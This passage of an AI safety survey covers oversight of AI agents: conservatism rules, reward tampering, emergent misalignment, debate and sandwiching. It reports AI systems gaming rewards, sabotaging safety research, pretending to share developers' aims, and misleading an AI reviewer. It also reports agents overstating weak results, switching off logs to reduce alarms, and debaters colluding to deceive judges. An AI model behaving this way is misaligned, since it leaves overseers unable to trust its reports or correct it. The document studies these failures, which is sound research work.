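A small average risk is not enough here. Suppose the risks of catastrophe over T = 1,000,000 decisions are allowed to add up to √T = 1,000. The average risk is then only 0.1% per decision, but the chance of getting through all the decisions without a catastrophe is 0.999^1,000,000, which is effectively zero. For a 99% chance, the agent has to keep the average risk to about one in 100 million. More generally, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) requires total regret to approach zero as the planned number of decisions grows, whereas in a low-stakes setting regret only has to grow more slowly than that number.

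Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either ask the mentor for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior is simple enough that an agent could learn it in a setting without catastrophes, their algorithm can learn it safely. Over time, both the agent's regret and the share of decisions on which it asks for help approach zero.

This is encouraging for routine work. An agent could learn which files the team never deletes and ask about anything unfamiliar. But the agent can only become about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor can't tell that a command will destroy the backups, asking first doesn't help. Approval in advance, as in MONA, has the same limitation.

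### Adjusting caution after each mistake

Developers may also want to control how often a system does harm while it is in use, without retraining it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, from May 2026, proposes a rule that makes an agent more cautious after a bad outcome and less cautious after a good one.

At each step, the agent proposes several actions and scores the usefulness U(a) of each. One of the options is always a safe fallback a₀, such as doing nothing. Several weaker evaluators also score every option. The rule adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for the fallback:

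Δ(a) = Σ |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|,

where q_i is the score from evaluator i. It then picks the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), where λ sets the level of caution. After each action, the rule observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the caution level:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the average loss that the developer is willing to accept, and η is again a step size.

With α = 5% and η = 0.3, a harmful action (ℓ = 1) raises λ by 0.285, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions offset the increase from one harmful action, so λ stays level on average when one action in 20 does harm.

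Suppose the network agent rates a change at 0.8 and doing nothing at 0.3, and the evaluators' scores for the two differ by 2 in total. The rule picks the change if λ is below 0.5/2 = 0.25. If λ is 0.1, the change goes ahead. If it then causes an outage, λ rises to 0.385, and the rule would reject the same change. After ten harmless actions, λ falls to 0.235, and the rule would accept the change again.

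The guarantee is that after n actions, the average loss is at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / n,

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ̄ is a level at which the rule always picks the fallback. If λ̄ = 3, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, the second term is 11/n, which is 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 actions. The proof uses the fact that every loss above the target raises λ. Once λ reaches λ̄, the agent does nothing harmful and λ falls again, so the excess losses can't keep accumulating. This holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary chooses.

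The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Every situation has a fallback that does no harm.
- The numbers of possible situations and actions are finite.
- The evaluators' scores distinguish every other action from the fallback. If they scored a harmful action exactly like doing nothing, no level of caution would stop it.
- The rule observes the loss after each action.

The paper relaxes the last of these assumptions. If losses become known up to D actions late, the bound over n actions rises by only D/n. A delay of 10,000 actions would add one percentage point over a million actions, although the same delay made Christiano's bound too weak to guarantee anything. The rule can tolerate such a delay because it only has to become cautious enough to fall back on a harmless action, not learn which actions are good.

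Random errors in the observed losses average out over time, but one-sided errors don't. If half of the harmful actions go undiscovered, the rule will hold the observed rate at 5% while the true rate is 10%. The gradual deterioration of the company's network would barely show up in the observed losses.

### How well the rule worked

The main experiment used 300 real programming problems from SWE-bench Lite. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to insert a security weakness into the most thorough solution. They never did this for the least thorough solution, which served as the fallback. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution, and each copy had only four random project files for context.

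The last column of the table is a calculation for comparison, not a result from the paper. It shows the solve rate we would expect if we ignored the reviewers and chose at random between the least and most thorough solutions, with the same share of sabotaged solutions.

| Target rate of sabotage (α) | Actual rate | Problems solved | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
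| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No restriction | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rule kept the rate of sabotage close to the target, as the theory predicts. In another test, the chance of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. The rule stayed within about two percentage points of its target, while a method based on majority votes went far above it.

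But the practical benefit was small. With a target of 5%, the rule solved about seven more problems than the fallback alone and accepted 15 sabotaged solutions. It did barely better than random choice would have, so the reviewers seem to have contributed little. The rate stayed on target because the researchers gave the rule feedback after each choice on whether the solution was sabotaged, which they knew because they had ordered the sabotage. A real company would often not find out about a hidden weakness until someone exploited it.

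The reviewers seem to have been more useful in the second experiment, in which an agent played text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical actions. In one game, the unrestricted agent averaged 21.5% on the paper's measure of violations and earned 54.0 points. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the agent earned 55.5 points. An agent that always chose the fallback earned 35.0. These are averages over ten runs of 100 steps each, and the scores varied a lot between runs.

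Even with perfect observation, the rule controls only a long-run rate. The network agent could make 40 harmful changes a day and still meet a 1% target. The rule also becomes less strict during a long period without harm, which makes it more likely to accept a dangerous action. The paper says the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes and recommends combining it with checks on individual actions. A command that could delete the company's only backups needs a check before the agent runs it, because the rule becomes stricter only after the loss.

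## Effects on alignment as consequences to be judged

An action can do lasting damage without destroying anything. Suppose the network agent proposes to replace the company's raw traffic logs with a short daily summary that it writes itself. This saves storage and reading time and breaks nothing, and the team can bring back the old logging whenever it wants. But until it does, the team has to judge the agent's changes from the agent's own account of them.

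In this proposal, *consequences for alignment* are effects on whether this AI system or later ones do what people want, and on whether people can correct them. An action can have such effects by changing what people later know, what they can correct, and what data they have for training. Rewarding an action can also change the model that took it, because a model that learns to cheat on one kind of task may start to behave differently on others. The damage from this change depends on the reward as well as the action, because the model stays the same if it cheats and the developer discards the attempt.

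### The argument, premise by premise

1. Some actions, or the rewards for them, affect how well people can judge and correct AI systems later.
2. These effects can outweigh the action's direct results.
3. If they do, a score that leaves them out ranks actions wrongly.
4. A score that includes them requires a prediction of how aligned the affected systems will be, and there is no agreed measure of that.

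If all four are true, an evaluator's estimates are least reliable for some of the effects that matter most.

The daily summary illustrates the second and third premises. Say it saves the company 50 points a year. The agent makes 4,000 changes a day, or 1.46 million a year. If losing the raw logs makes the team miss one more harmful change per 100,000 changes made, and each miss does 20 points of damage, the company loses 292 points a year. A score that counts only the savings is +50, but the true value is −242. A trial would probably not reveal the problem, because about three weeks in four would pass without an additional miss.

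*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a similar danger on a larger scale. A model in use today could weaken a developer's safeguards, either on purpose or because staff come to rely on it too much, and a later model could exploit the weakness. The reviewers came up with this scenario by brainstorming, so it doesn't indicate how likely such an outcome is.

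The best support for the fourth premise comes from *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. They point out that nobody can safely give a highly capable AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge what it implies about the AI in question. The premise is less convincing for current systems, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge.

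### Careful scoring, fixed rules and later correction

One reply is that a careful evaluator already counts these effects. V(a) includes them by definition, but the team still has to estimate them. If the summary causes one additional miss in a million changes instead of one in 100,000, it is worth about 21 points a year and the team should accept it. Few teams could tell these rates apart in advance, and this team would be using its own judgement to predict how much worse that judgement will become.

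A company could avoid the estimate by forbidding the agent to touch the logs, its own permissions, or the data used to train it. Such rules are easy to apply, and this one would have stopped the summary. But somebody has to recognise the dangerous kinds of action beforehand. The review of DeepMind's safety case gives two examples of severe harm from a single change that passed ordinary checks. In July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million. A rule against configuration updates and code deployments would have prevented both failures, but it would also have blocked much of the companies' normal work. Rules for the agent also don't stop a developer from accidentally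 rewarding a violation that nobody noticed.

The third reply is that people can correct their errors later, as scientists usually do. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that most 19th-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. That error lasted decades without causing a catastrophe, but a developer that wrongly concludes a powerful AI is safe may release it and suffer one before anyone finds the mistake.

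Even when the stakes are low, people can correct only the errors they notice, and actions like the daily summary make errors harder to notice. The possibility of later correction is a good reason to tolerate many ordinary mistakes, but not damage to the records and checks people need to correct them.

### Reward tampering

Some of these effects are accidents, but others raise the agent's reward, so training can encourage them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) studies the second group. Normally, an agent earns reward by changing the world to match its objective. In *reward tampering*, it changes the objective, or the information the objective depends on, so that the world as it is earns a high reward.

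Their running example is an agent that moves objects around a grid and receives

reward = diamonds in the goal area − rocks in the goal area.

With one diamond and three rocks, the most the AI system can earn at any one time is 1 point. If it can change the minus sign to a plus, it can earn 4 by moving everything into the goal area.

Everitt and Hutter use a *causal influence diagram* to find out when an agent has a reason to tamper. The diagram has a node for each decision, event and reward, and its arrows lead from causes to effects or show what information the agent has when it decides. An agent can influence only what is downstream of its decisions, and it benefits only from influencing what is upstream of its reward. It therefore has both the ability and an incentive to influence anything on a path from one of its decisions to its reward. But if every path from that thing to the reward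 passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent has an incentive only to get better information from it, not to control it.

We can apply this test to two of the network agent's actions:

- switching off logging → fewer alarms → higher score
- scanning for old machines → a better-informed next change → a safer network → higher score

In the first case, the alarms affect the score directly, rather than through a later decision by the agent, so the agent has an incentive to control them. In the second, the scan results affect the score only through the agent's next decision, so it has no incentive to falsify them. The positions of the diamonds also affect the reward directly, but moving the diamonds is the agent's job. The designer has to worry when the agent has an incentive to control something it should leave alone.

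Everitt and Hutter distinguish the following types of tampering.

| What the agent tampers with | Example on the company's network |
|---|---|
| The reward function | It edits the program that turns alarms into a score |
| The feedback that trains the reward function | It misleads the team into approving harmful changes |
| The input to the reward function | It switches off logging, so that fewer alarms are counted |

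Everitt and Hutter contrast tampering with *reward gaming*, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward without changing how it is calculated. An agent that closed every port because its score counts only break-ins would be gaming the reward. Tampering also differs from user correction, in which people change the objective themselves. Everitt and Hutter call an agent *weakly corrigible* if it has no incentive to prevent such corrections. A *strongly corrigible* agent also has an incentive to keep the means of correction working and to avoid hard-to-reverse changes that people might later object to. Such an agent would have a reason to keep the raw logs.

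Each solution they consider removes the problematic path from the diagram by changing the agent's objective. They prefer this to isolating or encrypting the reward function because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences. MONA also removes such a path, since it doesn't reward an early step for the scores that later steps receive.

The diagram shows what an agent stands to gain, but Everitt and Hutter note that its actual behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and chance. The test can also miss harm that doesn't benefit the agent. Suppose the agent deletes old records to free up storage, and the team later needs them to train the agent's successor. The deletion doesn't affect this agent's alarms or ratings, so the diagram shows no incentive to tamper, but the successor will still be harder to align.

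### AI systems that do alignment research

Evaluation is especially difficult when the AI's task is alignment research, because almost all of the work's value comes from its effect on later systems. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next and to estimate the chance that it is *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that this plan could fail even if none of the agents doing the research is trying to sabotage it.

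Their first reason is that agents trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. Some may be mistakes a person would rarely make, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

Their second reason is that separate pieces of research can share a weakness. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the next agent is scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results are meaningless. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly 50 times higher, even if the agents ran every experiment correctly.

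A study from August 2026 shows how well AI agents can do when researchers have already chosen the measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They tested each method by training a small model for about 30 minutes and running it on three to five benchmarks. The result on each benchmark was

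share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

so an improvement from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities did not count.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, they did better in Petri, an automated audit in which an AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

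Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unequal because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the AI's figure was the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues say that taking the highest score biases the AI's figure upwards, which is another case of the winner's curse.

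The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that enforced the rules, for example by disguising a banned plan. None of the methods that the paper reports as its best came from these 39 attempts, though the monitor may have missed other cheating.

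The measure captures part of the consequence that matters. The unseen benchmark and the audits are good evidence that the models learned more than how to pass particular tests. But Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks, and they describe their evaluations as only proxies for misalignment in real use. Agents also can't improve a score for a failure that nobody knows how to measure, such as a model concealing what it knows from an evaluator who can't check the answer.

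The same model did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of AI models, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results.

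They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, but they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak experiments and presented the negative results as substantial findings. AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and in their final reports they cited the one lenient review tool. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

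The evaluation covered only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, most research gets a much worse evaluation, because these reviewers had spent months on the same question. They judged the quality of the research, not its effect on later systems. The failures were also fairly obvious to experts, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry about flawed work that experts would find convincing. We can therefore learn little from the rejections about whether reviewers would catch a persuasive mistake.

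In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed testing the people responsible for AI research instead of the research itself. Independent auditors would select pieces of work at AI developers, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible, who would have to explain the work without AI help, as in a thesis defence. If they couldn't, they would have to stop developing it and hold back any release that depends on it until they could. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's authority to release anything.

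The proposal responds to the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues warned about. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

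An audit like this could show whether people understand a contribution they approved, but it would not require them to predict the contribution's effect on alignment. Staff would need to understand deeply the contribution's design and how the code behaves, without having to explain the root causes of the model's behaviour any better than the rest of the industry can. This is reasonable, since otherwise nobody would pass. But a team could explain every line of a new training recipe and still not know whether it makes the model more deceptive. Bodkin and colleagues have proposed the audits but have not yet reported a trial.

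### When rewarding a cheat changes the model

The obvious risk of rewarding a model for cheating on programming tests is bad code. A more worrying risk is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues first reported this in 2025. They trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Those models learned by imitating examples, so the result didn't show whether rewards could have the same effect.

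In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models that learn to cheat on programming tasks also misbehave on unrelated tasks. They taught models several ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through training on artificial documents that described them. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own programming tasks, where these cheats worked. On the unrelated tasks, the models that had learned to cheat sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

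In *inoculation prompting*, the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. Anthropic's models still cheated, but the instruction largely prevented the wider misalignment. The action and the reward were the same with or without the instruction, so an evaluator who looked only at the action could not have predicted the effect of rewarding it.

Other researchers have had mixed results with openly available models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat in most of the runs, but wider misalignment was inconsistent. In one of the worst runs, the average rate of misaligned behaviour across six tests was 12.8%. Almost all of this came from a single test, in which the model could frame a colleague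 for breaking financial rules and did so 65% of the time. The two models from OpenAI did not learn to cheat when artificial documents were their only source of information about the cheats. Two of the four models became more misaligned from reading the documents, before they received any reward.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. The study used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a correct program would fail and a cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran, would pass. It measured misalignment with Petri and two other evaluations, on a scale where higher is worse. Models that learned to cheat without any countermeasure scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in individual runs. With inoculation prompting, the scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues had found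 no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in their models.

Jose and Stastny also tried to achieve the same effect without changing the training instructions. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model adopted this view, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no countermeasure. A developer who relied on the model's stated view of reward hacking would have made the wrong prediction.

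It is unclear exactly what these models learn. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests that a shortcut on one task can grow into a general habit of pursuing whatever the model can get the evaluator to reward. The model might instead learn to act like a bad character, which would better explain why it frames a colleague when nobody rewards it for doing so. Or it might learn to cheat only under particular instructions. *Countdown-Code* (2026) provides some evidence for this, since two small models cheated almost every time when their instructions mentioned a loophole and hardly ever after the researchers removed the mention. But the experiment did not measure misalignment beyond cheating.

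Behaviour that depends on the instructions is convenient if the developer knows the trigger, but it can also hide misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers asked for the answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25%. It was still 22.3% when insecure code made up only a fifth of the mixture.

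Models first trained on insecure code could still give misaligned answers to prompts that resembled that code, even after further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After inoculation prompting, prompts that resembled the inoculation instruction could also bring out misalignment, even if they were innocent or meant the opposite. This effect was weaker but still present when the model learned from its own outputs, as in reinforcement learning. These models learned by imitation rather than from rewards, so the rates may not carry over to systems like Anthropic's.

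The results are a particular problem for a developer who lets AI agents search for training methods that improve safety scores. A method that removes a failure and one that confines it to unusual prompts can get the same score, unless the tests include such a prompt.

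## AI help for the evaluator and what it repairs

The security team can ask other AI systems to help it judge the network agent's changes, for example by tracing what a firewall rule does or looking for mistakes in the agent's explanation. This help mainly repairs two of the conditions for tracking consequences: that the evaluator understands the action, and that the action does not sway the evaluator.

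### Splitting a judgement into parts

*Iterated amplification* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) combines a person with many copies of a model to form a more capable evaluator.

1. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer directly, such as whether a proposed change is safe, and splits it into easier questions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
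3. The developer trains the model to give the combined answer in one step.
4. The person starts again with the improved model and harder questions.

If the person splits every question into ten easier ones, then after three rounds of splitting an answer can draw on 1,000 simple judgements, although the person never reads more than ten answers at a time. For the network change, the easier questions might be which machines use a port, what each machine does, and what would stop working without it. Nobody has to understand the whole change at once, but someone has to split the question well, and one wrong answer can spoil the result.

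*Recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, uses rewards to train AI assistants, starting with narrow tasks that people can judge for themselves, such as listing every customer a rule affects. People then use those assistants to help score an agent on a harder task, and that agent can later help them judge an even harder one. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hierarchy of reward models that ultimately rests on human judgement. If an early assistant learns to write lists that only look complete, every later score that depends on those lists inherits the error.

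### Critics and debates

An AI *critic* is a model that looks for flaws in another model's work. The network agent proposes a change, the critic lists what could be wrong with it, and the team checks the list before scoring the proposal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts earlier studies in which critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but also invented some flaws. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

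*Debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, gives both sides a chance to respond.

1. Two equally capable AI systems, often copies of one model, take opposite sides on a question, such as whether the company should make a change.
2. They argue for several rounds, and each can answer what the other has said.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which side is right.
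4. In training, one side gains what the other loses, so each can earn reward by exposing the other's mistakes.

### Training on a weaker evaluator's labels

*Weak-to-strong training* leaves the flawed score uncorrected and relies on the model to learn something better from it. A person or a weaker model labels, say, 10,000 configuration changes as safe or unsafe, and the developer trains a stronger model on those labels. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, note that the stronger model is sometimes more accurate than the labels it learned from.

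This is plausible when the mistakes in the labels are scattered, because the strong model may already represent what a safe change is in a way that fits most of the labels. But if the labeller always misses one kind of weakness, training favours a model that predicts the labeller's opinion, like the human simulator in the vault example.

| Method | What it mainly repairs | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
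| Amplification and recursive reward modelling | Understanding of the action | People can judge the parts and combine them correctly |
| Critics | Understanding, and resistance to misleading claims | The critic finds real flaws, and the evaluator checks them |
| Debate | Understanding, and resistance to misleading claims | Refuting a lie is easier than defending it |
| Weak-to-strong training | Understanding, without an explanation | The model learns the task and not the labeller's mistakes |

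Critics and assistants can also help an evaluator see more of the results when those results have been recorded but nobody has had time to read the record. None of the methods makes results arrive sooner. A critic may point out something valuable that the score leaves out, but people still have to decide how much it should count.

### What a critic can tell the security team

The team gave 28 points to the proposal to close a port that suppliers use for remote maintenance. Suppose the company has three years of logs showing that attackers rarely try this port, but nobody on the team has read them. A critic can find the relevant entries and explain why the benefit is closer to 1 point than to 30. The team can check the entries in a few minutes and lower the score to −1.

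A critic can also expose a misleading claim. The agent might truthfully write that no supplier has used the port for 90 days, and the critic might add that one supplier connects every January. In a debate, the critic has an incentive to look for omissions like this.

The change could also be harmful because the supplier services medical equipment. If this fact appears only in the supplier's own files, neither AI knows it, and they can't discover it by arguing. A good critic can at most point out that nobody has asked the supplier, so that the team does. But the team has nobody to ask about an intruder who has left no trace, and a simulation of next year's results would omit the intruder too.

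A participant may also withhold information. Suppose the agent left an account open on an old server during an earlier change, and no log records it. The agent would lose the debate by mentioning the account, and the critic has no information about it. A critic that had this information could win by revealing the account, if the team could confirm that it exists. However, Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. The rewards in a debate discourage this but don't make it impossible.

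### Is a lie harder to defend than to refute?

The case for debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with code review. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step to show that it works. The second disputes a single step, which calls a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading most of the code.

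In a debate, a liar has to defend every step of the argument, while the opponent only has to find one false step. If each round halves the disputed part, 20 rounds are enough to narrow an argument of a million steps to a single step. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debates of this kind let a judge with little computing power settle questions far too large to work through alone.

Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge answers the last small question correctly. But people can get even small questions wrong, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies a person questioning a single AI, bases its guarantees on two error rates: how often a check lets a false claim pass, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

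Debaters can also be evasive. In tests with human debaters and judges, reported in Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, dishonest debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The proposed remedy for AI debaters is *cross-examination*. The system saves a copy of the debater when it makes the vague statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so a debater that changes the meaning risks contradicting the copy.

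### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step contains the error.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A standard test shows it is not prime. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can argue that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which, they could use that ability to factor the number. So the honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof behind the test.

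A judge might realise that factoring is much harder than checking the test, so Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble. But as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. To build one, the debater repeatedly picks subclaims that are probably true if its answer is right and have an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in 1,000. The debater therefore almost certainly has a false subclaim to build its argument on, and doesn't need to know which one it is.

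The result looks to the judge like a long, honest argument. Suppose it has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. The honest debater can say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one. A judge who checks 50 steps at random will find the error 5% of the time. A dishonest opponent could make the same complaint about a sound argument, and the judge would usually find 50 correct steps in either case.

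Amplification has this problem too, because a person who combines 1,000 answers has no better way of finding the wrong one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough for us to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn it. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind. An expert may have good reason, from long experience, to be 90% confident but be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

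### Asking for probabilities instead of errors

A developer could prevent obfuscation by requiring the first debater to write out the entire argument in steps that people can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument can be too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the second debater's task instead. In *prover-estimator debate*, the second debater no longer has to locate the error.

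1. The *prover* answers the question and splits the case for its answer into subclaims.
2. The *estimator* assigns each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two debate that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

If the prover's argument hides an error that neither side can find, the estimator can assign low probabilities to many of the subclaims. The prover then has to show that one of these probabilities is unreasonable, which it cannot reliably do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the prover. An honest prover can also win against a dishonest estimator, but only if the prover's argument is *stable*.

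An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims cannot greatly change the probability of its conclusion. An argument that needs all of 1,000 subclaims to be true is unstable. If the estimator lowers each probability from 100% to 99.9%, the probability that all are true could fall as low as zero, because each subclaim might fail in a different 0.1% of cases. For an argument that needs only three subclaims, the same change lowers the conclusion's probability by at most 0.3 percentage points.

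This makes Barnes and Christiano's idea of a robust argument more precise, but if every efficient argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol still rejects them all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. For the security team, rejection is safe if the prover has to show that a change is harmless and the team does nothing otherwise. If the prover instead had to show that a change was dangerous, the team might dismiss a correct warning.

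The theorems also assume that people judge the final claims correctly, and they describe what happens at equilibrium, which real training may not reach. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how the paper defined stability. Three of the present authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

### How researchers test such help

Researchers can't score a method on questions that nobody can answer, so they need tasks that experts can check. *Sandwiching*, which builds on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, uses a model that is better at a task than the people supervising it but not better than experts. Non-experts supervise the model with whatever help the researchers want to test, and experts check the result only at the end. The help worked if the non-experts did as well as the experts would have.

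Bowman and colleagues tried giving evaluators AI help in 2022 by having people answer difficult questions with a chat model that often made mistakes. The participants did better with the model than either they or the model did alone.

Many later experiments use questions with known answers and compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had AI debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and more persuasive debaters improved their accuracy further. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested weak AI judges on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

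This contrast suggests that some of the benefit in the experiments with a hidden text came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, as Elasky and colleagues point out. They also note that researchers often made the single adviser defend an answer it would not have chosen, which makes consultancy look worse than it otherwise would.

### People and AI models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Participants chose between two specific statements, followed a debate or a session with a single adviser, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser. The researchers also ran the experiment with AI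 judges.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate improved people's accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but they started below 50%, so a debate that merely confused them into guessing would also have raised their accuracy to about 50%. Comparing final accuracy is more informative. It was 57.6% after debate and 48.8% with a single adviser, but with roughly 100 people in each condition, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

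Groups did best when the researchers combined separate verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones. Discussion after the debate added nothing. This suggests that a security team with several reviewers should have them vote independently before they talk.

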